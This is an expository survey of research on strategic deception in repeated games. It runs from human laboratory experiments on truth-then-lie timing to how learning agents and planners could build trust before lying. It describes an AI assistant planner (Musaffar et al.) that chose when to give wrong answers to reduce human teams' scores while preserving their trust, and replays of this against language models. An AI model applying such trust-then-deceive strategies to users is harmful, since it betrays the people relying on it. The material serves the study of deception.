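Between 2007 and 2019, 417 people took part in 23 sessions in a Paris laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and their pay depended entirely on the points they scored. A baseline session had ten receivers, eight human senders playing the opportunist and two machine senders. The computer paired senders with receivers at random for a 20-round game, then formed new pairs for the next, until everyone had played five games.

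In the baseline, the computer made each human sender tell 9, 10 or 11 lies over the 20 rounds, though the sender could choose when. In earlier one-round experiments, people had told the truth more often than theory predicts, perhaps because they dislike lying. Ettinger and Jehiel fixed the number of lies to study their timing separately from any such reluctance. They also told receivers that human senders lie about half the time, but not what those senders were trying to achieve.

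Whether a truthful phase counts as learned, imposed or merely observed depends partly on what the experimenters fixed. They imposed a quota of lies and the machines' honesty, but left the human senders free to lie in round 1. In four additional sessions without the quota, senders lied in 46% of rounds and used the truth-then-lie strategy as often as before, so the quota did not produce that strategy.

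### What people did

In the baseline, human senders told the truth for four rounds and then lied in the fifth in 28% of their games. That is twice the equilibrium rate and about nine times the 1 in 32 expected if they had chosen by coin toss.

Senders who used the strategy also earned more over the first five rounds, averaging 361 points against 292 for those who lied earlier (the experiment multiplied all scores by 100). In the sequential equilibrium, the two groups would have earned the same. To get more data for the 361 figure, Ettinger and Jehiel added what the machines would have earned by lying in round 5, but the human senders' own average was almost identical, at 360.

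The receivers made this possible by doubting too little. The reported counts imply that a sender who had not yet lied was more likely to lie in round 5 than to tell the truth. Of the 500 baseline games, 212 reached that round without a lie, 100 of them with machine senders. The other 112 are 28% of the 400 games with human senders, so practically every human sender who had told four truths lied next. A receiver who knew this would have set its doubt at about 0.53, but the receivers' average doubt was a little over 0.285.

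Ettinger and Jehiel sorted the receivers in those 212 games by what they did in round 5. In 57% of cases, the receiver's doubt fell or stayed level through the first four rounds and did not rise in the fifth. In 24%, it fell and then rose in round 5, as it would for someone who expected a lie there. The rest fitted neither pattern. Over the first five rounds, the cautious receivers had an expected score of 695 points and the others 615.

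The truthful phase itself raised trust rather little on average. Receivers' doubt started at 0.33 and was still above 0.28 in round 5, whereas a coarse receiver's would have fallen from 0.40 to 0.10. At the average levels of doubt, a lie in the key round would have earned about 2.24 points from a receiver whose trust had not changed since round 1, about 2.56 from one whose trust had grown by the observed amount, and 1.25 from one who had already caught the sender lying. Most of the strategy's advantage in the key round therefore came from the sender not having been caught lying earlier, and only a small part came from the trust added by the true messages.

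The timing of the lies is good evidence that the senders were aiming at the key round. Few of those who had told three truths lied in round 4, and almost all who had told four lied in round 5. Fifteen rounds remained, so they weren't lying just because the game was about to end. But the key round was the fifth in every session, so the experiment does not show whether senders would have timed the lie differently if the key round had come earlier or later.

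### An equilibrium with coarse players

*A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) had already modelled players like these. Each player has only coarse knowledge of how the opponent behaves and adopts the simplest theory that fits it. In equilibrium that coarse knowledge must be correct. Ettinger and Jehiel see the approach as a formal version of the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their circumstances. A receiver with coarse knowledge takes four true messages as a sign of an honest sender and overlooks the large reward for waiting.

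The equilibrium they apply to the experiment is called an analogy-based sequential equilibrium, because a coarse player treats many different situations as if they were alike. One quarter of the human players on each side are rational and three quarters are coarse. They behave as follows:

- Coarse senders do not see that their messages affect what receivers do. Truth and lies look equally good to them, so they choose at random.
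- Rational senders tell the truth in rounds 1 to 4 and lie in round 5. Afterwards it makes no difference to them when they lie, and they tell enough lies to bring their own average up to half.
- Coarse receivers become less and less doubtful until they catch a lie.
- Rational receivers imitate the coarse ones for four rounds and then raise their doubt to 0.50.

The last figure follows from counting. Out of 100 senders, 20 are machines, 20 are rational opportunists and 60 are coarse ones. About 4 of the coarse ones get through four rounds without lying, which leaves about 44 senders who have always told the truth. In round 5, the 20 rational opportunists and about 2 of the coarse ones lie, or about 22 of the 44.

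Rational receivers imitate the coarse ones because a rational sender who recognised them would change its plans. They lose some payoff in round 1 by choosing a doubt of 0.40, when 0.30 would be the best guess for that round alone. They make up the loss in round 5, when the sender expects them to be credulous.

A rational sender cannot tell which kind of receiver it faces, but the coarse ones are common enough to make waiting worthwhile. Its expected score from the strategy is

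0.36 + 5 × (¾ × 0.90² + ¼ × 0.50²) ≈ 3.71,

or 371 points on the experiment's scale, close to the 361 that senders earned. The model does worse for senders who lied early. It predicts 235 points for them, and they earned 292. Ettinger and Jehiel attribute the difference to receivers who kept trying to guess the state after they had caught a lie, when picking ½ would have been safer. A receiver who guesses 0 or 1 outright and is right half of the time gives the sender half of the round's weight instead of a quarter.

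### Was the model fitted to the answer?

Ettinger and Jehiel chose the share of rational players after seeing the results. In their model, a sender produces the pattern either because it is rational or because it is coarse and happens to toss four truths and then a lie. If β is the share of rational players, the observed rate requires

β + (1 − β)/32 = 0.28,

which gives β ≈ 0.26. The match with the 28% is therefore no evidence for the model. The sequential equilibrium has no such number to adjust, so a comparison of how closely the two theories fit the baseline is unfair to it, as Ettinger and Jehiel themselves acknowledge.

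The receivers' behaviour is a better test of the model, because the calculation of β did not use it. If a quarter of receivers were rational, a quarter should have become cautious in round 5, and 24% did. The model also predicts that cautious receivers will outscore the others by 80 points, and the actual difference was 79. The model fits the share of coarse receivers less well, since it predicts 75% and only 57% behaved that way. A separate statistical analysis, which allowed for noisy choices, gave a similar coarse share of 58%. With a third kind of receiver added, whose doubt is always one half, the estimates were 55% coarse, 30% rational and 15% permanently sceptical.

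The instructions may also have helped the model fit the data. Receivers knew how often human senders lied on average but not their motives, which is the same information the coarse receiver uses. Someone told only that human senders lie half of the time may reasonably assume that the chance of a lie is one half in every round.

Level-k theories, another account of limited reasoning, can also explain part of what happened. They assume that each person reasons a fixed number of steps and expects the opponent to reason one step fewer. A sender who expects a gullible receiver would tell four truths and then lie. But receivers who foresaw this would set their doubt at 0.8 in round 5, and senders who foresaw this doubt would tell the truth in that round too. Ettinger and Jehiel found almost no senders who told the truth through round 5 and no receivers with a doubt near 0.8.

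### Changing the rules

The variants are a harder test of the model, because Ettinger and Jehiel kept the share of rational players at one quarter throughout. The table compares how often each theory predicts the truth-then-lie strategy with how often senders used it. In the sequential equilibrium, all receivers would be cautious in round 5.

| Version | Sequential equilibrium | One quarter rational | Observed | Receivers cautious in round 5 |
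|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14% | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| 10% machines | 7.5% | 27% | 25% | 25% |
| Key round has weight 10 | 18% | 27% | 19% | 30% |
| Receivers know the senders' payoffs | 14% | 27% | 19% | 25% |
| No quota of lies | 14% | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Game ends after round 5 | 14% | 27% | 5% | 18% |

The sessions with fewer machines are the strongest evidence against the sequential equilibrium. Out of 100 senders, about 22 were opportunists following the strategy and 10 were machines. Rational receivers would have disbelieved the fifth message so strongly that the strategy would no longer have been profitable.

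The results for the heavier key round are less clear. Senders used the strategy in 19% of games, close to the 18% in the sequential equilibrium and well below the 27% in the coarse model. This alone favours perfect rationality, but the receivers again do not fit, since only 30% were cautious. The change from the baseline does not fit either, because people used the strategy less even though it had become more profitable. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that a more conspicuous key round puts more receivers on their guard and that senders anticipate this.

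When receivers knew that human senders wanted them to be wrong, the strategy was still profitable at first. Senders who used it earned about 380 points in each of the first two games, while other senders earned 298 in the first and 257 in the second. From the third game on, there was no significant difference. Facing the strategy made receivers much more careful. In the last two games, 60% of receivers who had already faced it were cautious in round 5, compared with 17% of those who had not. In the baseline, these figures were 30% and 3%. The groups were small, but the results suggest that receivers learn faster from being deceived when they understand why someone would deceive them.

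This learning did not show up in the overall figures for the baseline, where 56% of receivers failed to become cautious both in the first two games and in the last. Ettinger and Jehiel present their theory mainly as an account of inexperienced receivers, and argue that it remains relevant outside the laboratory because newcomers keep replacing people who have learnt to be cautious.

In another four sessions, receivers also estimated the probability that they were facing a machine. Those who never became cautious treated a true message in round 5 as no more informative than one in round 4. The cautious ones hardly changed their estimates after a true message in round 4, but became much more confident that they were facing a machine after one in round 5. They were right to, because an opportunist had little reason to lie in round 4 and a strong reason to lie in round 5.

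Neither theory explains the sessions that ended with the key round. The sequential equilibrium predicts no change, and the coarse model predicts that the strategy would be somewhat less profitable but equally common. Senders used it in only 12 of 240 games, compared with the 7 or 8 that coin tosses would have produced. Players readily found the strategy in the longer game, though it should have been easier to see in the shorter one. Of the 25 senders who reached the last round without having lied, only 12 lied there, although the stakes were at their highest and they had no later rounds to protect. Ettinger and Jehiel guessed that people are less inclined to expect naive reasoning from others when the key round is also the last.

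### Honesty as preparation, with a fixed record

*How to Lie If You Must* (2025), a later study, calls a truthful phase that the sender may later exploit "strategic honesty". It tests a computational model of a sender and a receiver on data from an online experiment. In the model, a deception succeeds only if the receiver accepts the false message as true, and the receiver's willingness to believe it matters more than the sender's decision to lie.

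In *The art of deception*, a student project at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Hu and Lim (2024) measured how much a source's record affects belief. They gave 1,023 people 30 arithmetic problems to solve under time pressure. Each problem had four possible answers, one of which was highlighted on the screen. The highlighted answer was correct in 0% to 80% of the problems, depending on the source. People were more likely to accept it when the source had been more accurate. Because Hu and Lim set the accuracy themselves, their experiment tested only receivers and cannot show whether a sender would choose to be honest first.

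They also describe a trade-off that limits the sender, since a more accurate source is easier to believe but has fewer opportunities to deceive. Suppose people accept the highlighted answer exactly as often as it is correct. A source that is right 80% of the time gives six wrong answers in 30 problems, and people accept about five of them. A source that is right half of the time gives 15 wrong answers, and people accept seven or eight. If all problems count equally, a deceiver does best with a mediocre record. A key round weakens this trade-off because one successful lie in that round is enough.

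## How an agent learns when to stop telling the truth

The students in the Paris laboratory knew from the rules that round 5 counted for more, and could plan for it. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may have only its score to learn from, so it has to connect the reward from a late lie with the truths it told several rounds earlier.

### Trust as part of the state

Researchers usually describe a task like this as a Markov decision process. In each round the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The state must contain everything about the past that still affects the future. "Decision state" is a clearer term here, because in sender-receiver games "state" already means the fact that the sender reports.

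A sender's decision state includes the round, since some rounds have higher stakes, and the receiver's trust, since trust determines how much reward a lie will bring. Each message brings an immediate reward and also changes how much the receiver trusts the sender at the start of the next round.

A small invented game illustrates this. It has four rounds, and the receiver's trust is

trust = (1 + truths) / (2 + truths + 2 × lies),

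counting all earlier rounds. Trust starts at 0.50 and rises to 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 after one, two and three truths. A lie in the first round lowers it to 0.25. A lie earns the stake of the round multiplied by trust, and a truth earns nothing. Unlike the receiver in Sobel's game, this one forgives, and two truths after a lie bring its trust back to 0.50.

Suppose the stakes are 1, 1, 1 and 5. The best of the 16 possible plans is to tell three truths and then lie, which earns 5 × 0.80 = 4.0. Lying in every round earns only

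0.50 + 0.25 + 0.17 + 5 × 0.125 ≈ 1.54.

Adding even one early lie makes the best plan worse. A lie in round 3 gains the agent 0.75 immediately, but it lowers trust in the last round from 0.80 to 0.50, which reduces the agent's payoff in that round by 1.50.

### How a late reward reaches the early truths

The value of a message is the reward it brings now plus the most the sender can earn afterwards. Someone who knows the rules can calculate these values by starting with the last round and working backward. For a sender that has told only truths so far, they are:

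| Round | Trust | Value of a truth | Value of a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 4.00 | 3.17 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 4.00 |

Telling the truth earns nothing directly, but in the first three rounds it is worth 4.00 because it leads towards a last round in which the receiver's trust is 0.80.

A learner starts without this table and may not know the trust formula. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, fills in the table by trial and error. The agent keeps an estimate for each message in each decision state. After sending a message, it moves the estimate towards

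reward now + γ × best estimate in the next decision state.

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. In the table above it is 1, so a point in round 4 is worth as much as a point in round 1.

Suppose that all estimates start at zero, that each update completely replaces the old estimate, and that the agent happens to play three truths and then a lie. In this first game, the estimate for the lie rises to 4.00, but the estimates for the truths stay at zero because the agent updated them before the lie's estimate rose. If the agent keeps playing the same sequence, the estimate for the third truth rises to 4.00 in the second game, since that truth now leads to a lie valued at 4.00. The estimate for the second truth rises to 4.00 in the third game, and the estimate for the first truth does so in the fourth.

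Other methods wait until the game is over and credit the total score to every message in it, so a single game is enough to reward all three truths. But each message also gets credit or blame for results it did not affect. For example, a truth in round 3 would share in the reward from a lie in round 1. The agent needs many games to average out these errors.

### When a truthful phase is worth learning

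The sender learns to build trust before lying only if the receiver remembers how it has behaved. If the receiver's trust stayed at 0.50 whatever the sender did, lying in every round would earn 4.0 and telling the truth three times before lying would earn only 2.5, so the sender would learn to lie from the start.

How much the receiver remembers also affects how long the sender should prepare, because the sender gains nothing from truths that the receiver has forgotten by the key round. Suppose the receiver uses the same formula but counts only the latest round. The sender's best plan is then to lie twice, tell one truth and lie again, for a total of 0.50 + 0.25 + 5 × 0.67 ≈ 4.08. If the receiver counts the last two rounds, the best plan is to lie once, tell two truths and lie again, for a total of 4.25.

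Uneven stakes make the truthful phase longer. When every round has a stake of 1, the best plan is one truth followed by three lies:

0.67 + 0.40 + 0.29 ≈ 1.35.

Telling three truths and then a lie would earn the sender 0.80. If the stake in the last round rises while the others stay at 1, a second truth becomes worthwhile when the last stake reaches about 1.5, and a third when it reaches 2.5. Unlike the enemy in the convoy game, this sender gains from telling one truth first even when all the stakes are equal, because it gives up only what a lie would have earned in that round, which is little while trust is low.

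The agent also has to be patient. With a discount factor of 0.5, rewards in rounds 2, 3 and 4 count for a half, a quarter and an eighth. At stakes of 1, 1, 1 and 5, three truths followed by a lie are worth only 0.50. The best plan is to lie first, tell the truth twice to rebuild trust, and lie again in the last round, which is worth 0.50 + 2.5/8 ≈ 0.81. The truth-then-lie strategy is best only if the discount factor is above about 0.69. Developers often train agents with a discount factor of 0.99, at which a reward ten rounds away would keep 90% of its value.

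Finally, the agent has to try telling the truth often enough to learn that it leads to a higher reward. Suppose it always picks the message with the higher estimate and its first message is a lie. The lie earns 0.50, the estimate for a truth stays at zero, and the agent will open every later game with a lie. Developers prevent this by making agents explore, which means choosing at random some of the time.

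A little exploration is enough in this game because the agent can reach the best plan through a series of small improvements. Replacing the first of four lies with a truth raises the total from 1.54 to 2.50. Replacing the second as well raises it to 3.25, and replacing the third raises it to 4.0.

A more demanding receiver would remove these intermediate rewards. Suppose its trust rises from 0.125 to 0.80 only if the first three messages are all true. Lying throughout earns 1.0, and telling only one or two truths earns less. An agent that prefers to lie but chooses at random 10% of the time tells the truth in 5% of rounds, so it would tell three truths and then a lie about once in 8,400 games. If the receiver required ten truths, the agent would tell ten and then lie about once in ten trillion games. An agent that learns by trial and error is therefore unlikely to discover a long truthful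 phase unless shorter ones also increase its reward.

These calculations assume that the receiver's rule never changes, and a partner that is learning too may stop rewarding the strategy.

### Opponents that count past actions

The receiver that remembers everything reacts only to the number of truths and lies, not their order. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) study opponents like this in general in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*. The players in their games don't send messages. Instead, one player, the optimizer, deceives its opponent by behaving one way until the opponent expects that to continue, and then doing something else. Their everyday example is the pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money.

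A count-based learner chooses its next move, or the odds of each move, based on how many times the optimizer has taken each action. It may count all rounds or only the last m. Ahmadi and colleagues pay particular attention to empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the action that would have scored best against all the optimizer's past actions. ERM is the best rule against a player that draws each action independently from fixed odds. The optimizer profits because the learner treats it as such a player when it isn't one.

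To measure the profit, one needs to know what the optimizer could have earned without deception. Ahmadi and colleagues define non-deceptive play as following fixed odds that the opponent knows. A player that announces it will toss a coin each round is unpredictable, but it is not deceiving anyone. The best that the optimizer can do in this way is its Stackelberg payoff, named after a model in which a leader commits itself first and a follower responds. The deception bonus is the rest:

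bonus = best total over T rounds − T × Stackelberg payoff per round.

One of their games can be described as a guessing game. The optimizer chooses heads or tails, and the opponent guesses heads, guesses tails or passes. The opponent takes a point from the optimizer if it guesses correctly and loses a point if it guesses wrong. If the opponent passes, it gets a tiny reward and the optimizer gets nothing. The best odds the optimizer can announce are 50-50. The opponent then passes every time, and the optimizer earns 0.

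Against ERM, the optimizer does better by alternating, starting with tails:

| Round | Earlier choices | Opponent | Optimizer | Optimizer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | heads (the default) | tails | 1 |
| 2 | 1 tails | tails | heads | 1 |
| 3 | 1 tails, 1 heads | pass | tails | 0 |
| 4 | 2 tails, 1 heads | tails | heads | 1 |

Rounds 3 and 4 then repeat until the game ends. Over 20 rounds the optimizer earns 11 points, all from the deception bonus. Playing tails in round 3 earns nothing, but it shifts the count so that the opponent guesses wrong in round 4, much as an early truth raises trust for a later lie. The opponent can't detect the alternation because it keeps only totals. The coarse receiver in the Paris experiment similarly failed to account for timing.

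The optimizer gets no bonus if one action is best for the opponent whatever the optimizer does, because the opponent's play then does not depend on the past. The optimizer may also need to plan ahead without gaining much from deception. In another of the games, the optimizer has one action that never earns it anything and one that always does. Playing the second action every time earns it 1 per round, but alternating between the two keeps the opponent responding in a way that gives the optimizer a large payoff every second round. Ahmadi and colleagues use this game to show that an agent that considers only the present round can do very badly. But the optimizer could earn almost as much by announcing that it will choose between the two actions at nearly even odds, so almost all of its gain comes from planning rather than deception.

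In 500 randomly generated games per setting, the average bonus against ERM was much larger when the players' interests were directly opposed than when their payoffs were unrelated. In both cases, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that deception offers little advantage when the players can cooperate.

### How hard it is to find the best sequence

An optimizer with few actions can quickly find the best sequence if the opponent responds only to how many times each action has been taken so far. The order of past actions doesn't affect the opponent, so a program only has to store the best total payoff for each combination of counts. A sender that chooses between truth and lies for 20 rounds has about a million possible sequences, but only 210 combinations of counts at which it has to decide.

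The search is harder when the opponent remembers only the last m actions, because the program also has to track which action the opponent will forget next. The exact method then has to consider every sequence of m actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with m. For long memories, Ahmadi and colleagues offer an approximation that guarantees at least half of the best total payoff, provided the optimizer's payoffs are never negative.

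The approximation divides the game into blocks of m rounds, where m is the length of the opponent's memory. The best sequence must earn at least half its total in either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks. The algorithm can therefore ignore what it earns in every other block and use those rounds to fill the opponent's memory with the most useful history. In the next block, it earns as much as that history allows. The result resembles a truthful phase followed by a period of lying, repeated many times, but the algorithm separates the two to make the calculation manageable. The best sequence may mix preparation and profit more closely, as in the guessing game.

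The optimizer may not need to know exactly how its opponent learns. If it has a list of possible learning rules, it can work out the best preparation for each, try them all, and increasingly use the ones that work best. This still guarantees about half of the best total reward, minus what it loses while learning, which matters little in a long game. The proof assumes that the optimizer has a neutral action that clears the opponent's memory, but a human partner would not forget so easily.

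When there are many actions, no fast method is likely to work in every game. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find a sequence of actions that comes within any constant factor of the best total payoff against ERM, even when the players' interests are directly opposed. A fast general method would also solve a large class of logic puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof turns such a puzzle into a game where each action sets one variable to true or false. The opponent exposes itself to a huge loss in the last round only if the earlier actions solve the puzzle.

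This result does little to protect the receiver of a message. In the proof, the number of actions grows with the size of the puzzle, but a sender that chooses between the truth and a lie has only two. The results carry over to cheap talk if "true message" and "false message" are treated as the two actions, the receiver finds out afterwards which it got, and its trust depends only on how many of each it has received. The model doesn't cover a receiver that also considers the stakes, as a rational one would.

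All these algorithms calculate a plan in advance rather than learn it by trial and error. In one of the games, the optimizer has five actions to choose from and needs 12,901 rounds to trick the opponent into a single mistake, earning nothing until the last round. An agent exploring at random would have practically no chance of finding that sequence of actions.

### A planner that misled people

No known formula describes how a person's trust changes, so an agent has to estimate how people will react. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023), by Zhuoran Lu and co-authors, presents a method that infers a person's hidden trust in an AI model and uses the estimate to decide when to make the model fail. People's trust fell most when the model failed on tasks where they were confident in their own judgement. But the attack was designed to make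 people rely on the AI less, so there was no reason to build trust first.

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker that had to preserve some trust to do damage. They recruited 75 university students in teams of three, and each team played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In every round, the students first answered on their own. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they believed, which gave a direct measure of trust. The team scored the points it had given to those with the right answer, and then learned what that answer was.

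For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the last fifteen, a planner decided whether it would give a right or wrong answer, aiming to lower the team's score. A wrong answer could lower the score immediately, but it also made the team less likely to believe the assistant later. The planner weighed these effects using a model of trust fitted to data. This is model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent plans by predicting the consequences of its actions, so it does not need to discover a good sequence by chance.

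Musaffar and colleagues compared two models of trust. The first, a psychological model adapted from work by Guo and Yang, represents trust as a probability distribution that shifts with each success or failure. If a failure weighs twice as much as a success, the average of that distribution follows the formula in the four-round illustration. The second model was a small neural network. The planner looked ahead to the end of the game with the psychological model and five rounds ahead with the network, and it did not discount later rewards in either case.

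The designers fixed the ten opening rounds, so the planner could not start lying earlier. It optimised only when to give wrong answers in the last fifteen. Answers in the opening rounds were 75% accurate, so that phase was not consistently truthful either. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, describes the AI as one that "strategically leverages helpful behavior to gain trust". That could be true of right answers the planner chose during the last fifteen rounds, but not of the first ten.

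Even in the last fifteen rounds, some of the assistant's right answers were not meant to build trust. To simplify the planning, Musaffar and colleagues assumed that the assistant would be right whenever all three students were right and wrong whenever all three were wrong, so the planner had a choice only when the students disagreed. There was no key round to save trust for, so the best the planner could do was alternate between doing damage and limiting its loss of influence.

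### How much damage it did

Teams scored less during the attack than expected from their first ten rounds. The drop was statistically significant for the 13 teams that faced the planner with the neural network (p < 0.01), but not for the 12 that faced the psychological model (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was also significant (p < 0.05). Musaffar and colleagues show the size of the drop in charts. The only percentages, 15% for the psychological model and 24% for the network, come from Papernotes' *Learning to Lie*, an online summary of the 2026 conference version, and are only a rough guide because they are second-hand.

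Harder questions do not explain the drop. The teams chose the difficulty themselves. In the rounds that Musaffar and colleagues tallied, the teams picked hard questions 47% of the time before the attack and 49% during it.

The experiment cannot show how much the planning contributed. Every team eventually faced a hostile planner, and none was given an assistant that made the same number of errors at random, which would also lower scores. Comparing the two planners only partly makes up for this, because they differed in more than their models of trust. The planner with the network minimised the team's score, while the other maximised the harm relative to a team without an assistant and had an extra term in its objective for the ratio of right to wrong answers.

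In the 2025 paper, the psychological model was also worse at predicting how students allocated their points than assuming that everyone received an equal share. According to the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Learning to Lie*, however, this model does not lag far behind the network.

It is also unclear whether the ten helpful rounds made the later lies more effective, because no team faced a hostile assistant from the first round. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that students may have started with a high opinion of the assistant from using systems such as ChatGPT, in which case it had little need to earn their trust. They also found that the network's predictions were about equally good whether it used none of the earlier rounds, the last five or all of them. If a member's past accuracy helps so little in predicting how many points it will receive, a long record of right answers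 may not have mattered much.

During the attack by the planner with the network, the students noticed that something was wrong and gave fewer and fewer points to the assistant's answers (p < 0.001 for the trend). Musaffar and colleagues argue that this distrust came too late to prevent the harm. The students did not learn to favour their best teammate or discount their worst, so losing trust in the assistant did not lead them to a better source.

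### The same games replayed to language models

Musaffar and colleagues then put the language models GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in the students' position. They showed the models who had been right in earlier rounds, what each player had answered and what the students had said in the chat, but withheld the trivia questions because the models might have been able to answer them. The models then divided 100 points among the four players. The replay was possible because the planner's decisions had depended on who had been right so far, not on how many points the assistant received.

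All four models scored significantly lower during the attack, although their instructions warned them that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose. Over the whole game, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the students and the other three slightly worse. Scores fell most for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that reason step by step before answering. Musaffar and colleagues propose that an early mistake grows as the reasoning continues, but they also note that these models' scores had more room to fall because they were the highest before the attack.

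Seeing the chat helped GPT-4o-mini considerably, while seeing the full history instead of the last three rounds made little difference. But the assistant also influenced the chat. In one conversation that Musaffar and colleagues reproduce, a student leans towards an answer only because the AI has given it. A language model that follows the students' discussion can therefore be misled indirectly, even if it gives the assistant few points. The replay also doesn't test how well a planner could exploit a language model's own trust, because the planner had timed its wrong answers for the students.

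## When both sides are learning: what reinforcement learning has produced

In the four-round game of the previous section, the receiver's rule never changed, so the sender could repeat the same plan in every game. If the receiver learns from one game to the next, the plan becomes less effective over time.

Suppose the receiver has played ten games that began with three truths, and the fourth message was also true in eight of them. The receiver gives the fourth message a trust of 0.80, so a lie there earns the sender 5 × 0.80 = 4.00. If the sender now lies in round 4 of every game, then after three more games only 8 of 13 fourth messages have been true. The lie is then worth 5 × 8/13 ≈ 3.08, less than the 3.25 the sender can get by starting to lie in round 3. The sender therefore lies one round earlier, the receiver learns to distrust that round too, and the truthful phase shrinks again.

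Once the receiver ignores every message, the sender no longer has a reason to tell the truth rather than lie, and training has led both players to the babbling equilibrium.

Sobel's enemy avoids this outcome because some senders really are friends. Self-play has no honest senders for an opportunist to imitate, but developers could add some. Suppose the convoy game has stakes of 1, 1, 1 and 5, and more than half of the senders are programs that always tell the truth. The receiver then does best to follow the fourth message, even if every other sender lies in that round. An opportunist earns 5 − 3 = 2 by waiting until then to lie and 1 by lying at once, so neither side has a reason to change strategy. With fewer honest programs, some opportunists have to lie earlier, as in Sobel's model.

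In a mixed-motive game, a sender may tell the truth in ordinary rounds only because it profits when the receiver acts correctly. Training can then produce several truths followed by a lie, even though the truths were not preparation for the lie.

### How much conflict communication survives

Early experiments suggested that learners with separate interests would not communicate. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of items. Agents that each pursued their own reward could negotiate fairly by exchanging formal proposals, but they made no effective use of a cheap-talk channel, whose symbols had no fixed meaning. Agents that shared their rewards learned to use it. Most research on learned communication still dealt with cooperative agents in 2020, according to Lazaridou and Baroni's survey that year, *Emergent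 Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*.

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) varies the conflict of interest between a sender and a receiver in steps to find out where communication breaks down. The sender sees its target, a point on a circle, and sends one symbol. The receiver then picks a point. The receiver's target, which it cannot see, lies a fixed angle b further round the circle. Each player's loss is the angle between the chosen point and its own target. At b = 0° the players share a target, and at b = 180° one player's gain is always an equal loss for the other. Without communication each player loses 90° on average, so a combined loss below 180° means the symbol carries information.

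Both players were small neural networks that started without a common language. For each of seven angles, Noukhovitch and colleagues tried 100 combinations of learning rates, network sizes and other settings, with 480,000 practice games in each run. The lowest combined loss the players reached rose roughly in step with the conflict. At angles up to 90°, they clearly did better than without communication. At 120° the messages became erratic and carried almost no information, and at 180°, after some instability early in training, they carried none. These are the best results from 100 settings, so they show that partly opposed agents can learn to communicate, not that they usually will.

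In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) compared the behavior of two learners with the theory of Crawford and Sobel. They used a coarse version of Crawford and Sobel's game in which the state is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The sender has six messages and the receiver has eleven actions. Each agent learns from a table of estimated rewards and experiments less as training goes on. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5.

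Exact honesty can be an equilibrium in this game up to a bias of 0.1, because the steps between states are too large for a small exaggeration. A sender that sees 0.4 and wants 0.45 would overshoot by claiming 0.6. In the trained pairs, however, the sender reported the exact state only when the bias was close to zero. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the pairs settled on either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one.

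When the bias is above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium. Just below 0.3, the sender can still credibly reveal whether the state is 0. With a bias of 0.25, a sender that sees 0 wants the receiver to choose 0.25. That is closer to 0 than to 0.6, the average of the other five states, so the sender tells the truth. With a bias of 0.35, it prefers 0.6 and would lie, so the receiver learns to disregard its messages.

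So communication between learners fades as their interests diverge, at roughly the point theory predicts. The exception came when Condorelli and Furlan made low states more likely than high ones. The receiver then earned less than it would have by ignoring the sender, and the sender earned more. They had no convincing explanation, but suspected that this happened because the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions.

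### When learning never settles

In *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026), the receiver adapts faster than any of these. It always knows the sender's current strategy and plays the best response to it, while the sender learns by trial and error. Calvano and colleagues had recommendation systems in mind, such as a rental platform that suggests prices to hosts.

They proved that none of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria is stable under this kind of learning once the bias exceeds a small threshold, which is 0.025 in their simulations with 21 states. The sender's messages keep changing. With a bias of 0.1, a sender that sees 0.20 wants the receiver to choose 0.30, so it learns to send the message that means 0.30. The receiver then learns to read that message as a lower number, so a sender that sees 0.30 does better with a higher message. Eventually the sender uses the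 messages it once sent for the lowest states only when it experiments at random. The receiver treats those messages as uninformative and picks a number near 0.5, so the sender starts using them for states near the middle, and the cycle continues.

At the top of the range, many states share one message. Below a cut-off, almost every state has its own message at any given time, so the receiver learns a great deal from the message. Both players earned more on average than in the best equilibrium of the one-round game. The constant exaggeration doesn't deceive a receiver that always knows the current code. If the receiver adapted more slowly than the sender, Calvano and colleagues expect that the messages might become more extreme or communication might collapse into babbling, but they did not test this.

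Condorelli and Furlan's pairs probably settled down because both sides learn gradually and eventually stop experimenting. The sender in *The Algorithmic Advantage* never stops experimenting entirely. Because any message might be random, the receiver relies on it less and shifts its action towards the average. Even when the players' interests were identical, this led the sender to exaggerate at the ends of the range, and training never produced complete honesty in the main simulations.

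Random exploration would disrupt a truthful phase in the same way. An agent that chooses at random between the truth and a lie in 10% of rounds sends a false message in 5% of rounds, even after it has learnt that the truth earns more reward. These false messages would disrupt a three-round truthful phase in about 14% of games. A receiver that trains against such a sender has to tolerate an occasional lie, or it will stop trusting partners that would have kept telling the truth.

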